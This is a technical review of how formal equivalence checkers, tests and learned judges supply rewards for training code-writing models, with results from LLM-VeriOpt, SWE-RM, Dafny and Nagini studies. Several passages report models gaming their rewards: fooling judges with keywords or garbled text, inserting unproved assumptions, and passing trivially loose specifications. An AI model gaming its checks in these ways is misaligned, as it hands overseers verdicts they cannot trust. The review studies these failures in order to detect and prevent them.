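Mistral-7B calls almost every pair equivalent, so it would work badly as a reward. Its accuracy doesn't show how badly, because on a benchmark with equal numbers of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs it scores 51%, about the same as guessing. The stronger judges have a high enough J to be useful, but they accept far more wrong programs than a sound checker would.

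### A judge that can abstain

The judges above had to answer yes or no, but FEAgent, the tool that Kachroo and colleagues built, can also return "unclear". It maps how the functions, branches and data in each program are connected, then proposes inputs for branches where the two programs might differ. Two separate runs of Claude Opus 4.6 each see only one program and predict what it will do with an input, because a model that sees both may explain away a difference.

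An ordinary program compares the predictions and applies fixed rules. It returns "equivalent" only if FEAgent has covered every required point of comparison and found no contradiction. If the predictions are unstable or important code is missing, it returns "unclear".

Kachroo and colleagues used FEAgent to check 331 patches that an agent running GPT-OSS-120B had written for SWE-bench Verified. All of them had passed the benchmark's tests, but FEAgent flagged 109 as different from the human fix. Running the code confirmed the difference in 94 of them, or 28.4% of all the patches. In one case, the human fix for a Django bug cleared a cache for every database, while the agent's patch cleared it only for the default one.

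Some of the 94 differences may be harmless, since a bug report often allows more than one reasonable fix. Still, a judge that predicted test results perfectly would have accepted all 94 patches. FEAgent's false-accept rate is unknown because Kachroo and colleagues did not audit the 222 patches it did not flag. So far, it is therefore useful mainly for finding counterexamples that someone can run, and its "equivalent" verdicts are much weaker evidence than a proof.

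### Checking the judge's argument

A logic engine can catch some of a judge's false accepts by checking its reasoning. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro decide whether 20 code changes, 12 of them from real code reviews, preserved behaviour. The model then rewrote the relevant code as a list of formal facts, such as "the value set on line 1 reaches line 8" or "line 6 runs only if c is true". The engine checked whether the two versions' facts matched for every variable that mattered.

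Gemini answered eight questions incorrectly, and the check caught six of the errors. In all six, Gemini had labelled two programs equivalent when they were not. In one case, the old code called a function named `has_value` and the new code tested that `IsEmpty` was false. Gemini's answer treated these as the same test based on their names, but they were different. The engine treats functions with different names as unrelated, so it did not accept the claim.

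This caution also made the engine reject three correct answers, including one about replacing a "switch" statement with a chain of "if" statements. In the other two of its eight errors, Gemini called equivalent programs different, and so did the engine.

Of the 20 pairs, 12 were different and 8 were equivalent:

| Method | Different pairs accepted | Equivalent pairs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
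| Gemini alone | 6 of 12 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Gemini with the check | 0 of 12 | 5 of 8 | 0.375 |

With the check, the judge's errors are more like a formal checker's, with no false accepts but many false rejects. The sample is very small, though, and Sistla and colleagues chose 15 of the questions because their method could represent the code accurately. Gemini wrote the facts, and nothing confirmed that they matched the code. If it misread a line, it could write a false fact that supported its wrong answer. A compiler tool could extract the facts instead, but Sistla and colleagues leave that to future work.

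### Learned reward models for software patches

A learned reward model can score a patch without an older version to compare it with. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained one on records of agents' attempts to fix real bugs, each labelled a success or failure based on tests. The model reads a complete attempt and scores it by the probability it assigns to the answer "yes, this fixes the issue".

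One measure of such a model is its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen successful attempt higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5. SWE-RM reached 0.768 on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, so it misranked about 23% of such pairs. Even so, using SWE-RM to choose among 32 attempts at each task raised Qwen3-Coder-Max's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 74.6%.

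A reward model that is good at choosing among attempts may still be a poor training reward. Shum and colleagues compared two reward models that raised the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used to choose among attempts. Training went smoothly with the first but collapsed with the second, which had an AUC 0.095 lower and scores about three times further from the actual success rates. Choosing the best attempt depends only on which one scores highest, whereas training uses every attempt's score.

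A good learned reward model can add to what tests provide. An agent trained with both tests and one such model, SWE-RM, solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained with tests alone. An agent trained with only SWE-RM improved faster at first but did worse later, probably because of errors in SWE-RM's scores.

### Why a judge becomes less reliable during training

A fixed test set measures a judge on the mistakes that models made when the set was collected. Training then makes the programs the judge accepts more common, including programs that are wrong in ways the test set barely covers.

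Suppose 20% of a model's attempts are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of those. Nearly all the rest are ordinary wrong programs, and the judge accepts 10% of them. But one attempt in 10,000 is a wrong program with a trick, such as a confident comment, that always makes the judge accept it. A test set of 1,000 wrong programs would probably not include the trick, so the judge would seem about 90% accurate.

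In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of program by the judge's acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After n rounds, the ratio of tricks to correct programs is

(0.0001 / 0.2) × (1 / 0.9)^n.

For the first few dozen rounds, the model improves as its ordinary mistakes disappear. After 73 rounds, tricks outnumber correct programs. By round 100, only about 5% of the programs are correct, but the judge accepts more than 99% of all the programs. A trick can also spread when the judge accepts every correct program. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training favours wrongly accepted answers over correct ones with the same reward.

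Experiments outside coding show the same pattern. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a model against deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact verifier measured its true score. With one weakened verifier, the reported score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With a language-model judge, the true score rose to 0.865 over 150 steps. The damage therefore depends on whether the model finds an exploitable weakness, which cannot be determined from the judge's initial accuracy.

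Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that making a judge more accurate could make it a worse reward. They trained models on mathematics problems, using a small language model as the judge of answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning the judge raised the share of correct answers it recognised in a fixed test from 49% to 62%, and a smaller share of the answers it approved were wrong. But the models trained with the fine-tuned judge reached a best average score of 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for those trained with the original judge. During training, the models had learned to produce text that the fine-tuned judge wrongly accepted. Judges that wrote out their reasoning were easy to fool with empty characters or garbled text, while those that gave only a verdict were more resistant.

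Optimisation can exploit a judge without changing any model's parameters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt to raise its score. The judge favoured certain keywords, and the rewritten prompt made the agent wrap every explanation in standard text full of them. The judge also agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories the developers had used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

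A judge's error rate can change even if nobody trains against it. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) applied the same judges to patches from 35 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The judges accepted a larger share of failed patches from more capable agents, even when Li compared failures on the same tasks. This may be because better agents make more convincing mistakes.

Correcting for the judge's past errors can make this worse. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of successful patches and 25% of failed ones, so J is 0.6. Two versions of an agent both solve 60% of tasks, but the newer one's failures are more convincing and the judge accepts 35% of them. The judge then passes 61% of the old agent's patches and 65% of the new agent's, an apparent gain of 4 points. The standard correction subtracts the old false-accept rate and divides by J:

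(0.65 − 0.25) / 0.6 ≈ 0.667.

The apparent gain grows to 6.7 points, although the agents are equally good. In Li's data, using corrections from an older version raised the average error in such comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

Li recommends checking a sample of both versions' current patches against actual test results. The judge's verdicts reduce this work only slightly. With 80 labelled tasks, adding them made the estimated difference between the versions only 5% more precise.

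## Turning the checker's verdicts into a training reward

A learned judge can become less reliable as the model it scores improves. An equivalence checker with sound proofs avoids that problem, but its verdicts still have to be converted into numbers. The simplest rule gives 1 for a proof of equivalence and 0 for anything else. But every program is equivalent to itself, so a model could get a reward of 1 on every task by returning the original code unchanged. The reward therefore has to include something besides equivalence, such as speed or resemblance to a known good answer.

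### The reward in LLM-VeriOpt

LLM-VeriOpt, built by Fang and colleagues, is the clearest case of a formal equivalence checker supplying a training reward. The model receives an unoptimised function in LLVM's intermediate representation and writes a simpler version. The checker, Alive2, then tries to prove that the new version can replace the original.

Each training task also includes the output of instcombine, a hand-written part of LLVM that applies thousands of small simplifications. The original function fixes the behaviour, while instcombine's output gives an example of a good answer. The reward combines the two:

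r = t(1 + a(1 + m)) + b

- t is 1 if the answer follows the requested format, and 0 otherwise.
- a is 1 if Alive2 proves the answer equivalent to the original function, and 0 otherwise.
- m is 1 if the answer is identical to instcombine's output, and 0 otherwise.
- b is a BLEU score between 0 and 1, which measures how many short runs of text the answer shares with instcombine's output.

Four possible answers show how the terms interact:

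| Answer | t | a | m | b | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with instcombine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Correct alternative | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Unchanged copy of the original | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Wrong answer that closely resembles instcombine's | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Any proved answer in the right format scores at least 2, and any unproved answer scores less, so resemblance alone cannot make a wrong answer outscore a proved one in the right format. Resemblance is mainly useful for ranking attempts when they are all wrong, since equivalence alone would then give the model nothing to learn from.

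The similarity terms also penalise correct answers that differ from instcombine's, so this reward mostly teaches the model to imitate instcombine. If these four answers formed a GRPO group, the mean would be 2.75 and the standard deviation about 0.77. The exact match would have an advantage of +1.62 and the correct alternative −0.19, so training would make the alternative less likely even though Alive2 had proved it correct. The alternative also scores only 0.1 more than a copy that improves nothing.

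### From imitation to speed

Fang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, and trained it in three stages that produced four models.

The first stage applied GRPO with this reward directly. The resulting model, Model Zero, produced verified answers for only 50.1% of the test functions, because too few attempts passed Alive2's check to guide the training. But the failed attempts were useful because each came with an error message from Alive2, so together they formed a collection of the mistakes this model tends to make.

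The second stage turned those mistakes into worked examples, each with a wrong attempt, Alive2's message and the correct version from instcombine. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples, along with others that were right first time, produced the Warm-up Model. It could draft an answer, predict Alive2's verdict on the draft, and then correct it. A further round of GRPO produced Model-Correctness. In this round the final answer earned r, and the prediction earned up to 1 more:

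- 1 if the model and Alive2 both judged the draft correct;
- between 0.5 and 1 if both judged it wrong, depending on how closely the model's error message matched Alive2's;
- 0 if they disagreed.

Over time the model got more drafts right at the first attempt, which made the written self-check unnecessary.

The third stage dropped both the self-check and the resemblance to instcombine. Let u be the estimated running time of the original function divided by that of the new one. The reward became

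r = 0 if Alive2 does not prove equivalence or if u ≤ 1,

r = min(1, (u − 1) / (U − 1))^γ otherwise.

U is the speedup at which the reward reaches its maximum. Fang and colleagues set U so that instcombine's speedup exceeded it on about a fifth of the training functions. The exponent γ is greater than 1, which favours large improvements. If U were 3 and γ were 2, for example, a function that ran twice as fast would earn 0.25 and one that ran three times as fast would earn 1.

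An unchanged copy has u = 1, so it gets zero reward, the same as a wrong answer. The model therefore loses no reward by attempting a risky rewrite instead of copying the code. This is acceptable for a compiler, which can run Alive2 on each answer and keep the original code whenever the proof fails. Model-Latency, the model this stage produced, was also free to find improvements that instcombine misses.

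Fang and colleagues estimated each function's speed by adding up LLVM's cost figures for its instructions on a 64-bit ARM processor. This works reasonably well for small simplifications, but it would penalise a change such as unrolling a loop, which can make the program faster even though it adds instructions.

### Results on functions that Alive2 could check

The training set contained 34,190 pairs of functions from the test suites of LLVM and GCC, another widely used compiler. A separate set of 4,386 functions tested the result:

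| Outcome, as a share of all test functions | Before training | Model-Latency |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 73.2% | 89.9% |
| Proved, but an unchanged copy | 56.8% | 1.5% |
| Proved and changed | 16.4% | 88.3% |
| Refuted | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid code | 21.1% | 3.0% |
| Inconclusive | 1.5% | 1.5% |

More than three-quarters of the untrained model's proved answers were copies, so its 73.2% figure is a poor measure of its ability to optimise. The share of refuted answers rose slightly after training because the trained model changed nearly every function. Among the changed functions that Alive2 either proved or refuted, the refuted share fell from about 20% to 6%, which is still too high to use the model's output without checking it.

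Model-Latency's functions ran 2.30 times as fast as the unoptimised code on average, and instcombine's ran 2.39 times as fast. The model did better than instcombine on 20.1% of the functions and worse on 22.6%. Choosing the better version of each function gave a 17% improvement over instcombine alone. One function originally stored two zeros in memory and read them back as a single number. The model replaced this with "return 0", while instcombine kept the memory operations.

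In one example, LLVM's instcombine pass reduced a chain of arithmetic on constants to −159, but the model left the chain unchanged. Fang and colleagues suspect that training had discouraged the model from doing arithmetic, which language models often get wrong. A reward that treats every failed proof alike can make a model avoid useful steps that it often gets wrong.

These results come from functions that suit the checker. Fang and colleagues removed every pair for which Alive2 ran out of time or could not prove instcombine's own output correct, along with functions longer than 2,048 tokens, and they built the test set the same way. The inconclusive rate of 1.5% is therefore weak evidence about ordinary code. When Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on complete programs, it reached a verdict on only about 22% of the changed functions. Even in the filtered test set, Fang and colleagues found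 a couple of wrong verdicts, probably because of loops.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from Alive2's verdicts, because text similarity affected the reward until the final stage and Fang and colleagues did not train a version without Alive2. They did fine-tune other models on the same pairs without reinforcement learning. Model-Latency had a higher share of verified answers and a larger estimated speedup than all of these, including one with 32 billion parameters.

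### Rewards from tests and simulation

A reward based on tests can cover programs that Alive2 could not handle. *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to speed up assembly code that GCC had already compiled at its highest optimisation level. Its 8,072 programs average 130 lines and include loops. The reward is 0 if the new program fails any test. Otherwise it is the measured speedup, so a program that runs 1.5 times as fast earns 1.5.

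The expected output for each test came from running the original program, so the tests also compare each answer with a reference, but only on the chosen inputs. After training, the share of answers that passed every test rose from 61.4% to 95.0%, and the average speedup rose from 1.10 to 1.46. Fang and colleagues note that accuracy drops to 0% without GCC's optimised code in the prompt, which suggests the model has learned to edit assembly code rather than write it.

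The 95.0% is not comparable with LLM-VeriOpt's 89.9%, because passing tests is a weaker requirement than passing a formal equivalence check. The tests run 96.2% of the lines and 87.3% of the branches, but a line can work on one input and fail on another. Wei acknowledges in a thesis on the same work that the model's assembly code has no guarantee of correctness and needs verification. When Taneja and colleagues used Alive2 on AI-written loops that had passed random tests, it showed that about 30% were incorrect.

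This reward also treats copies differently, giving an unchanged program 1 because its speedup is 1. A risky rewrite therefore earns more on average only if its speedup times its chance of passing exceeds 1. For example, a rewrite that runs 1.5 times as fast has to pass more than two-thirds of the time. This makes the model more cautious than LLM-VeriOpt's final reward does, which is sensible when no proof will catch its mistakes later.

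Some researchers use the term "equivalence checking" for testing on random inputs. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The checker runs the new design and a reference design on random inputs and compares the outputs. For a circuit without memory, it tries 100 sequences of 1,000 inputs each. For one with memory, it also works out how the clock and reset signals behave, because a simulation with the wrong reset would not test the intended function.

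The simulation both filtered the training data and supplied the reward. Zhu and colleagues took Verilog code from GitHub, had one language model describe it, and had another write new code from the description. They kept a description for reinforcement learning only if the new code matched the original in simulation, which removed many descriptions that left out something important. During training, an answer earned 1 if it had the right format and matched the reference, and 0 otherwise.

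Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on RTLLM v1.1, a benchmark of circuit design tasks, from 57.4% to 72.9%, even though the checker used for the reward misses many subtle faults. When Zhu and colleagues had a language model plant errors in circuits with memory, the checker's simulation caught only 65% of them. It wrongly rejected just 0.3% of designs when it compared them with themselves. If the model's own errors were equally hard to detect, J = 1 − a − b would be about 0.65, enough for the model to keep improving as long as it did not learn which errors pass.

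A formal circuit checker would catch the faults that simulation misses, but it works best when the two designs have the same registers. A model that writes a design from a description may arrange the registers differently from the reference design, which makes equivalence harder to prove and may explain the appeal of simulation.

### When nearly every attempt fails

Requiring a proof can make rewards extremely rare. Poon and Miceli Barone (2026), in *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write new versions of Haskell functions. In half of the attempts, the new version had to be equivalent to the original and come with a proof that the tool Liquid Haskell could check. In the other half, it had to behave differently and come with an input that showed the difference. A second model then tried to tell which pairs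 were equivalent.

Only 34 of 1,750 attempts (1.94%) at an equivalent version produced a valid proof. The model supplied a valid counterexample in 903 of 1,750 attempts (51.6%) at a different version. Poon and Miceli Barone considered reinforcement learning but decided against it, partly because of the rare rewards and the computation required. Instead, they used the verified pairs to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning.

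The problem for GRPO is easy to estimate. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.0194, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability

(1 − 0.0194)^8 ≈ 0.85.

The model would learn nothing from about 85% of groups, and it would have to write about 55 programs for each group that contained a success. The true figure would probably be worse, because successes tend to cluster on the easiest functions. Zhu and colleagues use a training method that discards groups in which every answer gets the same score and generates new ones until the batch is full. This keeps useless groups out of the update, but the programs in them must still be written and checked.

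The few equivalence proofs that Poon and Miceli Barone obtained may have helped, but the experiments are too small to settle this. After training on 937 pairs, 34 of them with proofs, the second model scored 69.8% on EquiBench's Python pairs that differ only in variable names. Training on 1,839 pairs with counterexamples alone gave 61.4%. But in a smaller comparison, with about 150 pairs in each training set, counterexamples alone did better on this category (65.8% against 63.2%) and slightly worse on two others.

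A less accurate score can be a better reward if it differs more between attempts. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained DiffuCoder, a model that writes a program by repeatedly refining a rough version. Rewards from tests stayed near zero because almost every attempt failed. The researchers replaced them with a score from Pylint, which looks for likely errors and poor style in Python code without running it. DiffuCoder scored 67.1% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, when trained with this reward and 53.9% when trained with tests.

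Pylint cannot check whether a program does what the user asked, and much of that gain may have come from better formatting, since a reward for putting the code in the right format gave 65.2%. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the Pylint reward gave 15.5% and the test reward 14.9%, a much smaller difference. A graded score can get training started, but it also has to measure progress towards a correct program.

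### Credit for each part of a proof

A failed proof can provide such a score. Ma and colleagues checked programs against written specifications instead of reference programs, but the same method might help with equivalence proofs. The model receives a fixed specification and writes a program and the notes, such as loop invariants, that the verifier needs to prove the program correct. It has up to 20 turns to call the verifier, run the program and submit versions, and its best submission counts.

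To check a program, the verifier breaks the proof into obligations. Some are postconditions, which state what must be true of the result. Others require that the program satisfies the preconditions of the functions it calls, stays within the bounds of its arrays, maintains its loop invariants and eventually stops. If N is the number of obligations of one type and e is the number of errors of that type, the program's share for the type is

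max(0, N − e) / N.

The obligation ratio, Ω, is a weighted average of these shares. When the model has to write code, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. Suppose a task has three postconditions and two safety obligations, and a program fails one postcondition. Then

Ω = (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 ≈ 0.78.

A pass-or-fail reward would give this program 0, the same as a program that did not compile. Ma and colleagues count the obligations from the specification before the model starts, so the model can't raise its share of proved obligations by adding easy ones, such as the invariant "true".

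The reward also needs protection against programs that pass for the wrong reason. A model could weaken the specification or tell the verifier to assume a step without proof. An integrity audit therefore compares the submitted specification with the original, clause by clause, and searches for unproved assumptions that the model has added. The final score is Ω, plus 2 for a complete proof that passes the audit, minus 1 for a changed specification and minus 3 for an assumed step. This gives a strict order:

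| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumed proof step | −2 or less |

The reward must penalize submitting nothing, because most genuine attempts score close to zero early in training and the model could otherwise learn to give up.

On DafnyBench, 10% to 45% of submissions failed the audit at the start of training, depending on the size of the model. For the largest model, the rate later fell close to zero. In one case the specification was impossible to satisfy, so the model inserted an assumption, and the verifier reported that every obligation held. After the audit penalised this, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass.

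Ma and colleagues compared their reward with two alternatives, using a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and programs from DafnyBench that it had not trained on:

| Training | Proof notes only | Program and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on known proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Credit per obligation | 76.7% | 93.5% |

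Partial credit made a difference of about 28 of the 124 test programs when the model had to write both the program and the proof, but only two of 129 when it had to write only the proof notes. All the trained versions have a slight advantage in this table because Ma and colleagues chose each version's best checkpoint using the same test programs.

Ma and colleagues also used a second model, which they trained only to write proof notes and then froze. It rewrote the notes in each submission, and they counted whichever version scored higher. Without this specialist, the main model reached 88.7%. The pass-or-fail run also had its own specialist, so the comparison in the table is fair.

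### Results on real software issues

SWE-Proof is closer to everyday programming. Each task has a specification for the verifier Nagini and a small Python program that represents the behaviour needed to resolve a real issue. Training raised the share of the 109 test tasks where the 35-billion-parameter model could write the program and its proof from 56.3% to 100%. When the model had to supply only the missing proof notes, its success rate rose from 3.1% to 68.8%, which shows how partial credit can help when complete proofs are rare.

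Partial credit has limits. On the same proof task, none of the models, which ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, ever solved more than 3.4% of the test tasks.

Ma and colleagues also had the large model write the actual change to the project. The share of issues it resolved, as judged by hidden tests, rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. The proof covered only the separate Python program, and the reward for the change came from tests. In a run without the specialist, the share went from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no clear upward trend. With 109 issues, each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points. Learning to prove the small program may help a model repair the real one, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

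Equivalence checkers could give similar partial credit. A symbolic execution tool could report the share of the old program's paths on which the new version agrees, and a GPU checker could report the share of output elements it has proved. The count should come from the old program, for the same reason that Ma and colleagues fix their obligations in advance. Otherwise, a model could raise its score by adding many trivial branches that all match. Even then, a program that is right on 99 of 100 paths might fail on the one that most inputs take, so a complete proof would still need a large bonus.

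### How to score an inconclusive verdict

Fang and colleagues record inconclusive verdicts separately in their results, but their reward treats them the same as refutations. Ma and colleagues also treat a timeout as a failure. This guards against false accepts but penalises correct code that is too hard for the solver to verify.

Giving such programs half a point seems like a fair compromise, but GRPO can turn it into full credit. Suppose a group of eight has six refuted programs, with a score of 0, and two undecided ones, with 0.5. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.217, so each undecided program has an advantage of

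(0.5 − 0.125) / 0.217 ≈ 1.73.

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the partial credit, so the two programs that receive it get the same advantage as if the checker had proved them correct. On tasks where the model cannot write a correct program, it would learn to write code that the checker cannot analyse.

Leaving undecided programs out of the calculation avoids rewarding them directly. But training would still penalize refuted programs and make them less likely, so wrong code that the checker can't decide would gradually take their place.

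Developers can avoid much of the difficulty with inconclusive verdicts by choosing suitable tasks. Before training, they can run the checker on each old program and a known good rewrite, and drop the pair if the checker cannot reach a verdict. Fang and colleagues did this, which is why their reward did not have to account for inconclusive verdicts. However, the model gets no practice on the removed functions, which may include most of those with complicated loops or memory use.

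A developer could instead use tests or fuzzing to score every attempt at the tasks removed in this way. This would keep difficult code in the training set, though with a less reliable reward. GRPO compares scores only among attempts at the same task, so it would never compare a program that passed tests with one that had a proof. None of these studies tried this approach.

### What each check costs

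The checker has to run on thousands of attempts, so small differences in its speed matter. If a model made eight attempts at each of LLM-VeriOpt's 34,190 training functions, Alive2 would check about 274,000 programs. At one second each, that would take 76 hours of processor time, which 64 processor cores could finish in just over an hour. Proofs written by a language model, like Trivet's, would take far more computation.

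Timeouts can easily use most of the budget. Suppose 80% of checks finish in one second and the other 20% run until a limit of 60 seconds. The average is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 60 = 12.8 seconds,

and the undecided programs account for 94% of the time. Lowering the limit to 10 seconds reduces the average to 2.8 seconds, which strengthens the case for short limits in training.

Verification added less to Ma and colleagues' training time than updating the model or generating its answers. Each training step for the largest model took about an hour on 32 graphics processors. Just over half of that hour went on updating the model and about a third on generating answers, leaving less than a sixth for calculating the reward. Each check was limited to 30 seconds for Dafny and 90 for Nagini. Shortening the time limit did not make a step any faster, because many checks ran while the model was still writing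 other answers. The system also stored each result in case the model submitted the same program again.

Simulation takes even less computation. Zhu and colleagues checked 15 designs per second with 32 processes, or about two seconds of processor time per design. A training system could therefore reject code that does not compile, run a few tests, and call the solver only for programs that pass. These early checks would not weaken the final proof, as long as no program could earn the full reward by passing tests alone.

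### The missing comparison with a learned reward

None of these studies trained the same model on the same tasks once with a formal checker and once with a learned reward model. Fang and colleagues compared their system with supervised fine-tuning, and Ma and colleagues compared theirs with fine-tuning and with a pass-or-fail version of its reward. Their results show that a model can be trained on a formal checker's verdicts, but not that this works better than training on a learned reward.

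In an earlier version of their system, Ma and colleagues used a neural network to predict how well each attempt would score, and calculated the advantages for training from its predictions. The training reward rose, but the share of unseen programs that passed verification fell. The network had learned to predict the large penalties, which were easy to recognise from the text, but largely missed the progress of the proof. Because the network learned from the verifier's scores and did not replace them, this result is only indirect evidence about learned reward models.

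Shum and colleagues compared tests with their learned reward model, SWE-RM, and found that a combination of the two did best. This is the closest comparison in software engineering, but it included no equivalence proofs, and most of its tasks were bug fixes, which have only a partial reference.

A direct experiment would train two copies of a model, one on the checker's verdicts and one on a learned reward, using the same refactoring or optimisation tasks and the same amount of computing power. The final evaluation should use neither reward, and could instead combine much longer proof attempts with heavy fuzzing. The choice of tasks would matter as much as the choice of reward. Keeping only functions that the checker could decide, as in LLM-VeriOpt, would remove the code on which a learned reward has the clearest advantage, because a learned reward can score every program.

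## Keeping the model from exploiting the checker

A sound checker never proves a false statement, but it checks only the statement it receives. If a model can earn the same reward for an easier statement than the one the developers intended, training will favour the easier one. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) distinguishes this problem, in which the model exploits unstated assumptions about what counts as correct, from interference with the testing environment.

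The reward does not reveal when a model is exploiting the checker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports that, in simulations with a small neural network, the share of accepted answers rose while the share of correct ones eventually fell. The training signal did not distinguish correct answers from wrongly accepted ones, so only a separate audit could have revealed the decline.

### Weak specifications in a Dafny training run

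In an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs. The verifier checked each program against a written specification, not a reference program. The 618 training tasks were programming exercises translated into Dafny. A program earned 1 if Dafny verified it and 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification. It earned 0 if it did not compile, changed the specification or told Dafny to skip a proof.

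On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, which the thesis also gives as 2.2% and 58.1%. Because of the partial credit, these are not quite pass rates. If every unverified program had compiled, the pass rate p at the peak would satisfy

p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.581,

which gives p ≈ 0.53. Dafny therefore verified between 53% and 58% of the programs.

Some of these programs did not solve the exercise. Tan read the model's answers to five tasks at successive stages of training and found two kinds of faulty specification. One exercise, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least zero, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Another included a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model called it. That program is correct, but writing it teaches the model as little as copying the original function did in LLM-VeriOpt.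 The model had not altered either specification, so both programs passed the checks for cheating. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the increase came from such shortcuts.

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, how well the specification matched the exercise, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. Of these, 1,149 passed. In a new run on the filtered tasks, the average held-out reward started at 0.003, peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The much lower peak fits the idea that loose specifications had inflated the first result, but the filtered tasks also came from more sources, excluded easy exercises and used a different answer format.

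Training could still work on the filtered tasks. It raised the share of held-out tasks that a 30-billion-parameter model verified from 5.4% to 31.1%. The model could try each task up to four times and saw Dafny's error messages after each failure. The thesis's abstract gives the starting figure as 9.7%, but that is the smaller model's final reward in the previous run.

### Verified programs without a postcondition

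A model can also produce nearly empty proofs without any training pressure. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier system in which a language model writes Dafny programs and a compiler translates them into Python. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs (99.1%) that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for HumanEval exercises.

Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny proved basic properties such as termination but nothing general about the result. Another 3.4% had a postcondition that did not refer to any predicate or function in the separate specification file, and only 1.9% had one that did. That last share was similarly low on two other sets of Python exercises, at 2.7% and 2.3%.

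The model was probably following its instructions, because the worked example in the prompt had no postcondition either. Most of the programs were also right, with 92.6% of all attempts passing HumanEval's basic tests. Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing link to the specification does not prove that a postcondition is empty. "The result is twice x" can be a complete requirement without naming a predicate. Conversely, a postcondition could pass their check by naming a predicate that is always true. The 94.7% is therefore stronger evidence of thin proofs than the 1.9%.

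The VCG system accepts a component only if its postcondition refers to the specification. On two sets of Rust exercises, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) still failed hidden tests. These failures could come from incomplete specifications, or from faults in the translation from Dafny to Rust, the test set-up or the tests themselves.

Passing the hidden tests did not show that the specification was complete either. For the 1,316 verified programs in the second set that passed, Vempaty and colleagues ran the postconditions as small programs to see whether they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 of the 1,316 (41%) passed this check and three related ones.

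### Seven gaps, with their signs and remedies

Weak specifications are one of several ways in which a favourable verdict can cover less than the developers intended:

| Gap | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial answer | Very short or unchanged programs earn high rewards | Reject loose specifications and reward improvement as well as correctness |
| Narrowed precondition | Ordinary inputs fall outside the proof | Fix the allowed inputs before the model starts |
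| Undefined behaviour in the reference | The old code is undefined on inputs that users supply | Repair the reference or drop the task |
| Bound too small | Proved code fails on larger inputs | Test large inputs and use stronger proofs on a sample |
| Assumption in place of a proof | The proof contains gaps or extra axioms | List what each proof depends on and reject anything unapproved |
| Wrong model of the environment | Proved code behaves differently when it runs | Test the model against the real system |
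| Solver bug | Two solvers disagree, or a certificate fails | Have an independent program check the certificate |

*SpecRL* gives an example of a weak specification that combines a narrow precondition with a loose postcondition. The program returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The precondition requires the array to be non-empty, and the postcondition requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. SpecRL tests the specification by running the program and changing its outputs. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], it replaces the correct answer, 5, with 14, 100 and 3, and for an empty array it replaces −1 with 99.

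The weak specification rejects only the 3 and scores 1/4. Removing the precondition and requiring the result to be in the array whenever the array is non-empty raises the score to 3/4. To reject the 99 as well, the specification must state what happens when the array is empty. Developers could use altered outputs in the same way to test a specification before training on it.

Refinement lets the new code do anything wherever the reference code has undefined behaviour. If the model cannot edit the reference, it can exploit only the undefined behaviour already there, which developers can look for before training.

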